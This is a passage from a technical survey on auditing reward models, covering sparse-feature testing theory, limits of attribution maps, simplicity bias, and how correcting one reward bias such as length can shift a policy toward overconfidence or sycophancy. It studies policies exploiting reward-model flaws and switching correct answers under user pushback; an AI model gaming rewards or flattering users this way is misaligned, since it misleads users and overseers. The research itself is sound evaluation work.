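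The flipped inputs may look nothing like those in D, which makes the method powerful. In the earlier example of a rule x₁ XOR x₂, where x₂ is always 0 in training, flipping x₂ reveals at once that the rule uses it. (The theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will reject this rule for k = 1, because the rule agrees with x₁ on every input from D.)

The auditor must also choose later queries based on earlier answers, which a fixed benchmark of edited answers doesn't allow. When the distribution is unknown, Chen and colleagues prove that any test with fixed queries needs at least on the order of 2^(k/3) of them, provided the total number of features is at least 200 times k. That is about ten queries for k = 10 but a million for k = 60, so fixing the queries is a serious problem only for models that use many features. For uniform data, the difference between fixed and adaptive queries is much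 smaller. *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) shows that a test with fixed queries then needs about k^(3/2)/ε of them.

### Testing for a few directions

If the model depends on a few directions instead of a few listed features, the search can't work by halving a set of separate coordinates. *Is your function low-dimensional?* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2018) studies this problem for yes-or-no functions whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution. This distribution suits the problem because rotating the inputs leaves it unchanged, as *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (2020) notes.

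No test works without a further restriction on the rule, because a rule on a single direction can reproduce any outputs the auditor has seen, as with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on in the last section. De and colleagues therefore limit the surface area s of the boundary between yes and no, giving more weight to parts of the boundary where inputs are common. This area is about 0.4 for a flat boundary through the centre and about 100 for a square wave that switches every 0.01 units.

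With this limit, a number of queries polynomial in k, s and 1/ε is enough, regardless of the number of inputs n. The method estimates gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. If a function depends on only k directions, all its gradients lie in the space those directions span, so the auditor can count the independent gradients. *Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (2024) explains that queries help because they let the auditor estimate these gradients, which is much harder from random samples.

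An auditor with a reward model's weights can compute its gradients exactly. The guarantee still doesn't carry over directly, because real activations may not be normally distributed. Also, learning the function, rather than testing it, takes on the order of (s·k)^(O(k)) queries, which grows very quickly with the number of directions, k.

### When explanations save queries

An auditor often wants to know about just one feature. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a classifier sensitive to a feature if the two inputs in at least one exact contrast pair get different labels. It calls such a pair responsive and measures sensitivity by ε, the share of all pairs that are responsive.

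Random testing works for any model. If at least 1% of pairs are responsive, a random sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including one. If none of the 300 is responsive, the auditor can conclude that the share is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

Yadav and colleagues ask whether an auditor would need fewer queries if the model's owner supplied an explanation with each label. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation, which gives the nearest input with a different label, can reveal which features the model uses. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the classifier's weights. If the weights are (3, 0, 4), the difference points along (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the zero means that the model ignores the second feature.

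An anchor explanation instead gives a region around the input in which the label stays the same. In the worst case, this doesn't help the auditor. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the owner could truthfully report that multiplying all the features by the same positive number leaves the label unchanged, which is true of every such classifier. The bound on queries is then about the same as for learning the classifier without explanations, on the order of d log(1/ε) for d features. In experiments with more typical anchors, the auditor needed far fewer queries, less than half as many on one dataset of incomes.

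For a decision tree, the explanation is the sequence of tests that led to the label. The auditor changes one tested feature at a time to reach new branches, and stops when the feature of interest appears. The auditor may have to visit every node, but Yadav and colleagues usually found the feature much sooner. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Dataset and depth of tree | Nodes in tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
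|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Every tree in the table used the feature in question. Showing that a tree does not use a feature would require ruling out every branch, so these averages don't measure how many examples or queries that would take.

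The results also assume that the owner tells the truth. An auditor can check an anchor by sampling from its region, but estimating its accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples, far more than the 300 pairs needed for random testing at ε = 0.01. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one can be computationally hard for some kinds of model. A large reward model has no short decision path to report, and its linear final layer gives weights on activations, not on features of the text. Of the methods analyzed here, random testing transfers most easily to large reward models.

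### Can attribution maps replace queries?

An attribution method gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The saliency map that Michaud and colleagues used in the grid world is an example. If these numbers were reliable, an auditor could identify the relevant features without changing any inputs.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used attribution methods can fail to do better than random guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference inputs. Linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is fairly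 rich, as it is for neural networks, and that the auditor draws the conclusion from the attributions alone.

Suppose a model's score depends only on length. The reference answer has 100 words and scores 0, while the answer under examination has 200 words and scores 2. Completeness requires the attribution for length to be 2. But the score might rise steadily with length, or it might peak at 150 words and be falling by 200, so the auditor can't tell from the attribution whether adding ten words would raise the score. If the score rises to 2 at 150 words and returns to 0 at 200, the attribution is 0, even though the score depends only on length.

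Scoring a few answers of other lengths would distinguish all these cases. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once an auditor has a precise question, repeated evaluations of the model can work better than a complicated attribution method. The theorem concerns what can happen for some model in a rich class, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead on the networks people train. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, since they aren't complete. If the score is smooth enough, gradients directly show the effect of adding ten words, but they give no information about larger changes.

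### An experiment with hidden cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on image classifiers with planted cues, which were a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each cue accompanied one class in the training images. They called a classifier spurious if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and normal if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

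They compared the explanations in three ways:

- The known-signal measure asks whether a spurious model's explanation of an image with the cue points to the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares spurious and normal models on images without the cue. High similarity means that the explanations give no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models on images with the cue. High similarity means that a normal model can look spurious.

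Adebayo and colleagues scored attribution maps on a measure of visual similarity, treating 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. With the hospital tag on X-rays of hands, gradient maps scored 0.65 on the known-signal measure, 0.37 on cause for concern and 0.51 on false alarms. Guided Backprop, another attribution method, scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.68 on the same measures. It was the best at pointing to a known tag, but also the most likely to raise a false alarm. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

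They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The similarity of 0.37 between the two models' maps is somewhat ambiguous evidence, since it is only weak by their own scale. But an auditor normally has no clean model for comparison, and couldn't identify the tag from differences between maps of images that don't contain it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The explanation methods were SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image; TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a concept the user supplies; and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

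| Explanation | Normal model, cues unknown | Spurious model, cues unknown | Normal model, cues known | Spurious model, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. SmoothGrad and TCAV users who didn't know about the cues still rated it one point lower than the normal model, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But a rating of 3 would do little to prevent the release of a faulty model.

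These results cover image classifiers and methods available by 2022. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which how well attribution methods worked depended on the task and the type of cue. An auditor can still use an attribution map to choose features to test, as Michaud and colleagues did.

### Text features rarely change one at a time

The theorems about queries assume that an auditor can set every feature independently, but some combinations of text features are impossible. A halving step on 1,000 features might require a nine-word answer with twelve hedging phrases. Even when the answer is possible, the language model that writes it can introduce side effects like those described earlier. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a side effect that sends the search into the wrong half, a ten-step search succeeds only about 60% of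 the time.

Changing individual tokens avoids this problem, since a reward model returns a score for any string. The theorems then apply with the token at each position as a feature. But length and tone aren't properties of any one position, and inserting a word shifts every later token.

Halving is more practical between two versions of the same answer. If a rewrite that reverses the model's preference consists of 16 separate edits, applying the first eight shows which half contains an edit that reverses it. Repeating this within that half finds such an edit in four steps overall. Which edit it finds can depend on their order, because an edit may reverse the preference only after others have brought the two scores close together.

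An auditor could also look for suitable pairs among existing answers. Blais lists testing with queries restricted in this way as an open problem. With 100,000 answers and 20 independent features that are each present half the time, about 95,000 pairs differ in exactly one feature. With 50 such features, the expected number is 0.0002. Real features are correlated, so some of these pairs are more common and others are much rarer, such as a long answer and a short one with equal detail.

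## Do trained neural networks behave like sparse models?

The guarantees for sparse models rest on three assumptions. First, the learned rule depends on at most k features (or k directions). Second, the learner picks such a rule that fits the training data. Third, the new data match the training data on every feature that the learned rule or the true rule uses. In the census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues, an ℓ₁ penalty helped satisfy the first two. Developers usually train large neural networks without such a penalty, so the assumptions may not hold for them.

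### Few weights, few active units or few inputs

A network can be sparse in its weights, its active units or the inputs it uses, and the theorems are about inputs. A linear model that adds up 1,000 features uses all of them with only 1,000 weights, while a network with 1,000 hidden units that all take the same two features as input has 3,000 weights. Deleting most of a network's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses few features.

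Activating few features per response also doesn't guarantee that a model relies on few features overall. SARM, the reward model built from a sparse autoencoder, uses few of its features for any one response. But different responses activate different features, so the model as a whole may use nearly all of them.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use "sparse" in another sense, to describe training examples that are few and far apart. They prove that when a classifier's steepness is limited, the classifier with the lowest training loss on such data responds to changes in only one direction at each training example. That direction differs between examples, so the classifier can still use many directions overall. A single direction at each input is expected for a reward model, because it has only one output and so its gradient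 at any one response is always a single direction.

Ordinary networks probably never meet the first assumption exactly, because gradient descent starts from random weights and rarely sets any of them to zero. Whether the small leftover weights matter depends on the new data. Suppose a score has a main part that uses five features, plus 0.01 times each of 1,000 other features, all independent and standardised. On the training data, the sum of these extra terms has a standard deviation of only 0.32. If new data raise each of the 1,000 features by half a standard deviation, the score rises by 5. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, because the learned rule uses all 1,005 features and most of them have shifted.

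### Counting the directions a network uses

One way to estimate which directions matter is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. If ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output f at the point x, the AGOP over m inputs is the matrix

G = (1/m) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Its eigenvectors are directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along that direction. If the output depends only on k directions, at most k eigenvalues are above zero.

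Squaring the slopes before averaging them reveals dependence that linear reliance misses when positive and negative slopes cancel. The earlier score, z² − 1, where z is standardised length, has slope 2z. This is positive for long answers and negative for short ones, so the average slope is zero. The average squared slope is 4, so the AGOP shows the dependence clearly.

For a variety of classification tasks, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports a correlation above 0.97 between a trained network's average gradient outer product (AGOP) and a matrix that summarises its first-layer weights. This suggests that the first layer emphasises the input directions that affect the output. It doesn't show that these directions are few, because two matrices can be highly correlated while both have hundreds of large eigenvalues.

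The same work introduced the Recursive Feature Machine, which alternates between fitting a predictor and using the predictor's AGOP to reweight the inputs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses this method to find directions that represent concepts in AI models. It recommends the method when a concept depends on several directions, or non-linearly on one. But the AGOP is computed from the fitted predictor, so it shows which directions predict the concept, and the AI model's own output may depend on other directions.

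The theory is most complete for linear Recursive Feature Machines. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) connects the linear method to classical algorithms for sparse recovery. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) adds noise and regularisation but covers only the linear case.

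None of these studies measures the number of relevant directions in a deployed reward model. An auditor with the weights could compute the AGOP of the score at any layer, but the count would depend on the layer. At the last layer of most reward models, the count is one by construction. At earlier layers, probably no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the auditor would have to choose a cutoff, and rescaling the activations would change the eigenvalues. Gradients also describe how the score responds to tiny changes in the activations, and there may be no edit to the text that produces those changes.

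### What gradient descent learns first

The second assumption is that the learner picks a sparse rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what networks learn when several features predict the label equally well. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it.

Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on a dataset in which a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the two classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 coordinates also predicts the label perfectly, but its positive and negative examples lie in five alternating bands, so a rule needs four thresholds to use it. When they shuffled the first coordinate between examples, the trained networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling all the others hardly changed the predictions. A wide network still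 used only the simple coordinate when 249 banded ones were available.

The same result held for images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to learn from the photographs alone.

These networks are strongly sparse, since they used one feature where they could have used 50. But sparsity doesn't explain which feature they used, because a rule based on any of the banded coordinates also needs only one. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, so the networks used a single direction rather than a single coordinate. That makes them closer to subspace juntas than to k-sparse rules.

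Another experiment weakened the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while banded coordinates with seven bands still predicted it perfectly. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and reached 94–95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, so they also fitted most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, presumably by memorising them. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the banded coordinates and reached 100%. A learner that chose the sparsest perfect fit would have used a single banded coordinate even with the simple feature present.

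These problems are small or artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that early work on simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because it had no general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Staircases and leaps

Thresholds and bands describe the difficulty of a single feature. For rules that combine several features, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a measure called leap complexity. Let each feature be +1 or −1, and compare two rules that use the same four features:

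x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first is a staircase, and the second is a parity. In the staircase, x₁ affects the output on its own, so a network can learn it first. The network can then learn x₂ from the term x₁x₂, and each later feature in the same way. It can't learn the parity one feature at a time, because no three of the parity's four features predict the output without the fourth.

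A rule can be written as a sum of products, and the products can be put in different orders. For each order, we count the new features that each product adds and take the largest count. The rule's leap is the smallest of these largest counts across all orders. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with n independent, balanced features, gradient descent on a standard network needs about n steps to learn a rule of leap 1 or 2, and about n^(leap − 1) steps for larger leaps. Each step uses a new example. The table shows these step counts for 1,000 features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

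| Rule | Features used | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase with four terms | 4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Staircase with ten terms | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Parity of three features | 3 | 3 | 1 million |
| Parity of four features | 4 | 4 | 1 billion |

If the conjecture is right, gradient descent learns a rule on ten features about a thousand times faster than a rule on three. Under the sparsity theorems, the rule on three features should be easier to learn, because their bounds on the number of examples grow with the number of features, k. Gradient descent therefore tends to learn simple rules, but not always those with the fewest features.

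Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for some rules on normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of gradient descent. In an experiment with 100 features and a rule with several large leaps, the error stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the network found the next group of features. An auditor shouldn't take the numbers literally, because training that reuses examples may need fewer of them, and real text features are neither independent nor balanced.

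### A spurious feature that is easier than the real one

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses parity and staircase functions to study how a spurious feature affects the learning of a genuine, or "core", feature. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature depends on some of the entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature depends on fewer, different entries and matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are irrelevant. At λ = 0.5, the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

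In the main parity runs, the spurious feature was the product of four entries and the core feature the product of ten. In the staircase runs, the spurious feature was a sum of seven terms and the core feature a sum of 14, each converted to yes or no by a threshold. The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and trained on new examples at every step. Qiu and colleagues measured what it had learned on balanced data, where the two features are unrelated.

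With parities, the network relied entirely on the spurious feature before learning the core one, while with staircases it learned parts of both at the same time. Simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a point, beyond which the delay grew sharply. With unlimited examples, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99, but with limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance.

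Part of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose one part of the network already makes the best use of the spurious feature and gives probability λ to the label it indicates. In a share λ of the examples the feature is right, and the predicted probability is off by 1 − λ. In the rest it is wrong, and the prediction is off by λ. The average error is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient towards the core feature is proportional to this error, so it shrinks by a factor of

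4λ(1 − λ).

This is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99, which fits the finding that weak correlations hardly matter.

It also makes length bias harder to explain this way. If we treat the human choices in Chatbot Arena as the true label, their 57.1% agreement with length gives a factor of 0.98, so length should barely slow the learning of other features. The strong length bias of many older reward models must have had other causes as well. Limited data is a plausible one, because a model has little to use except easy cues if it can't learn what makes an answer correct from the available comparisons.

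### Spurious features that remain after training

In these experiments, some hidden units responded mostly to the spurious entries and others mostly to the core ones. At λ of about 0.6, the weights of the spurious units shrank once the network had learned the core feature. At high λ, those units kept their weights, even with regularisation.

To explain this, Qiu and colleagues write the network's output as γ_c × core + γ_s × spurious and find the value of γ_s that minimises the loss for a given γ_c. At λ = 0.9, the best γ_s is 2.2 when the network hasn't learned the core feature (γ_c = 0). They say the best γ_s falls to zero as γ_c grows without limit, but by my calculation from their loss function it falls only to 1.1, half its starting value.

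The network then classifies every example correctly, since γ_c is much larger, but its output still depends on the spurious feature. If a reward model depended on length in the same way, it would give the longer of two equally correct responses a 75% chance of winning. Contrast pairs would reveal this dependence, but an accuracy test on pairs with one correct response would not.

Label noise can help here if it is independent of the spurious feature. The best γ_c is then finite, and a network that reaches it no longer benefits from using the spurious feature. But annotators who mistake length for thoroughness produce noise that depends on length.

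Qiu and colleagues also tested methods that automatically find examples where the spurious feature is wrong. These methods train a model briefly, assuming it learns the spurious feature first, and use its mistakes to flag those examples. They worked well on parities. On staircases, where the network learns both features together, the overlap between the flagged examples and the ones where the feature was wrong stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the flagged examples more weight in training didn't improve accuracy on the hardest group.

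### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but still uses the spurious one, a developer may need to change only the last layer. The developer keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on balanced data, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson in which this matched the best methods on many benchmarks.

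In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, retraining worked by reducing the last layer's weights on the spurious units relative to the core ones. It helped most early in training, and a small amount of balanced data gave the largest improvement. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data with a heavy ℓ₁ penalty also made the network significantly more robust.

The method can't add a core feature that the earlier layers haven't learned. It also works best when separate units carry the two features. That was easier in these experiments because the features used separate entries, whereas in text, length and completeness depend on the same words. To balance the data, the developer must know the spurious feature, or at least have examples where it misleads. The ℓ₁ version doesn't have this requirement, and it resembles the penalty that Yao and colleagues applied to a reward model's final layer.

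### Sparse dependence on earlier tokens

The third assumption, that new data match the training data on the relevant features, closely resembles one in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) study when a model trained on short texts also works on longer ones. In their theory, the correct output depends on k tokens, and the rest of the text is random background. The k tokens have the same joint distribution at every length, but their positions vary between texts. A model can therefore use every position overall while using only k tokens in any one text.

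They study an idealised transformer that applies attention to sets of k tokens at once. Suppose some model of this kind has an error of at most δ at every length. They prove that the model with the lowest average error on lengths up to L then has an error at a greater length M of at most

η_L × η_M × L × M² × δ,

where η measures how unevenly the relevant tokens are spread over the possible positions. The proof requires the relevant tokens to lie within a fixed distance of one another, and the model to use only relative positions. Giving related tokens matching position numbers, a technique called position coupling, can remove the distance requirement.

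The theorem is strongest when δ is zero, because the error at the longer length is then zero too. Otherwise the bound is very loose. In a natural case where η equals the length, going from 50 tokens to 500 multiplies δ by about 300 billion. Golowich and colleagues did not try to optimise this factor.

Their experiments support the general idea better than the bound does. They trained real transformers to compute the parity of a few marked bits in sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained with up to eight marked bits were almost perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens, but they failed even on short sequences that had more marked bits than they had seen in training. Models trained with up to ten or twelve marked bits did well at the training lengths, but on longer sequences they did worse as the number of marked bits grew.

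Golowich and colleagues also trained a language model on ordinary web text with a context of 64 tokens, then extended the context to 128. They looked for the five tokens in the earlier half of the context that most helped the model predict the next token. Keeping only those five tokens from the earlier half improved its predictions about as much as keeping the whole half.

This is evidence for sparse dependence on distant text, but not on the text as a whole, since the model always saw the most recent 64 tokens. The researchers also chose the five tokens using the correct next token, which favours tokens that happen to help. The chosen tokens differ from one prediction to the next, so the model isn't k-sparse in Aaronson and colleagues' sense.

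A reward model has a different task, because it gives one score to a whole response. If that score measured only length, the model would use a single feature but still depend on every token. Responses longer than those in the training data would change the distribution of that feature, and the theorem for sparse models would give no guarantee.

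## Does a clean audit still hold once a policy is optimised against the reward?

A policy optimised against a reward model produces different responses from those in the audit, so a measurement on the audit distribution may not hold on the policy-induced distribution. The transfer theorem for sparse models doesn't help, because it requires the joint distribution of the relevant features to stay the same, and optimisation raises scores by changing those features.

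Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward, which depends on how much more likely it makes each response than the reference policy does. Park and colleagues found that this implied reward was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data, but substantially correlated with it on the trained policy's own responses. When they penalised length in training, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the implied reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

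### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often find one bias, correct it and train again. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that reduces reliance on one spurious feature but changes the policy's use of another, without improving true quality.

For example, suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is −0.4, so longer responses tend to hedge more. The score is 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and the drift penalty β is 1.

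With normal features and a linear score, the optimal policy's weighting by exp(score / β) moves the averages and leaves the spread unchanged. Each feature's average shifts by its covariance with the score, divided by β:

- length: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3
- confidence: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3

Removing the weight on length makes the linear reliance on length exactly zero, so the reward model passes a length audit. But optimisation still shifts the policy by −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 in length, and by 0.5 in confidence. Confidence rises more than before, even though its weight is unchanged, because the length bonus had favoured long responses, which hedge more, and so had partly cancelled the confidence bonus.

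The correction removed the score's reliance on length, but the policy responds to covariance. The corrected score still has a correlation of −0.4 with length, so the responses become shorter than the reference policy's. An auditor who knew both weights and the correlation could have predicted this. In practice, the auditor may not be measuring confidence at all, or may have measured the correlation on responses unlike the policy's.

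### A taxonomy of outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained at the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changed and whether the average of any uncorrected spurious feature changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
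| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for a clean result, because quality does improve. Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because it removes a feature that carried real information about quality. To tell these causes apart, a developer can try applying different fractions of the correction. If some fraction improves quality over the original reward, the correction was just too strong.

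The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. A length correction that made the policy less overconfident would therefore also appear in the right-hand column. An auditor needs to know which way the feature moved before concluding that a new bias has replaced the old one.

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to build the correction. In one of their examples, the score includes length plus the square of length, so it falls and then rises as responses get longer. An audit centred on typical responses measures a reliance of 1.0 on length, so the correction subtracts a length bonus. An audit centred on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter measures −1.4, so the correction adds a length bonus. With the same reward model and reference policy, average quality falls by 0.10 after the first correction and rises by 0.14 after the second.

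### Why audit scores can't separate these outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit.

The proof constructs four reference policies and keeps everything else fixed. The score is length + confidence + quality, the correction removes length, and β is 1. The three features are independent in the audit data, but in the reference policies' responses, length is correlated with the other two to different degrees. By the formula above, removing length changes the average of each of the other two features by the negative of its correlation with length.

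| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The original proof has +0.5 in the first column where this table has −0.5, so confidence falls instead of rising. The argument is the same.)

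All four rows use the same audit data, reward model and correction, so their audit scores are identical. Adding more pairs, or a new set of pairs that tests sycophancy, can't change this unless the auditor looks at the optimised policy's responses. Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 and style-controlled accuracy on RM-Bench have the same limitation. Chatbot Arena compares policies, but it measures quality without tracking the other spurious features, so it can't separate the two columns of the taxonomy.

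A matching theorem shows that an auditor can determine the outcome from the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature under both optimised policies. The proof only involves looking up the result in the taxonomy, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. With finite samples, Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning against at least two reference policies of different origins, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

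They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but the policy then behaves as if β had doubled. A change in spread can therefore make a perfect correction look like a failure. Suppose the score is quality + length, the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the reference policy's responses, and β is 1. Removing length leaves a perfect measure of quality, but average quality rises by only 1 under the corrected score, compared with 1.5 under the original. This counts as overcorrection under the taxonomy.

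The original score did better because it pushed the policy much further from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected score to its original spread, which in this example means multiplying it by √3. The policy then moves as far as it did under the original score, and quality rises by 1.73.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's score, and trained four policies at each penalty for 600 steps on general instructions.

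They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each policy also output a probability that its answer was right. The AUC in the last row measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
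| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the deterioration. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong.

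The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The highest penalty also overcorrected for the length bias. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the penalty of 4 was enough to bring them slightly below their starting length. At that setting, the signs of overconfidence were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear harm came when the penalty pushed responses well below their original length.

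Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that reward models tend to favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. They didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would be one way to check. If confidence still rose and accuracy still fell, the result could be explained without redirected pressure from the reward model. They also measured confidence and accuracy on trivia questions rather than on the kind of prompts used in training, so these aren't quite the averages the theorem requires.

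The length penalty didn't clearly change sycophancy. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% at a penalty of 4 and 60% at 8. But this measures only one kind of sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. After accounting for the model and the post, they found that responses endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, though the association alone doesn't show that it would.

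### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study: that study's linear probe and a calibration method by Huang and colleagues. The calibration method fits a smooth curve of score against length across all responses and subtracts it from the scores.

As in the earlier best-of-N test of the probe, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt, before and after each correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and from the grade-school mathematics questions used earlier. For AlpacaEval, the table gives the average correlation between score and length within a prompt, and the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's. A win rate above 50% is an improvement.

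| Reward model | Original correlation | Correlation after calibration | Correlation after probe | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
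| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

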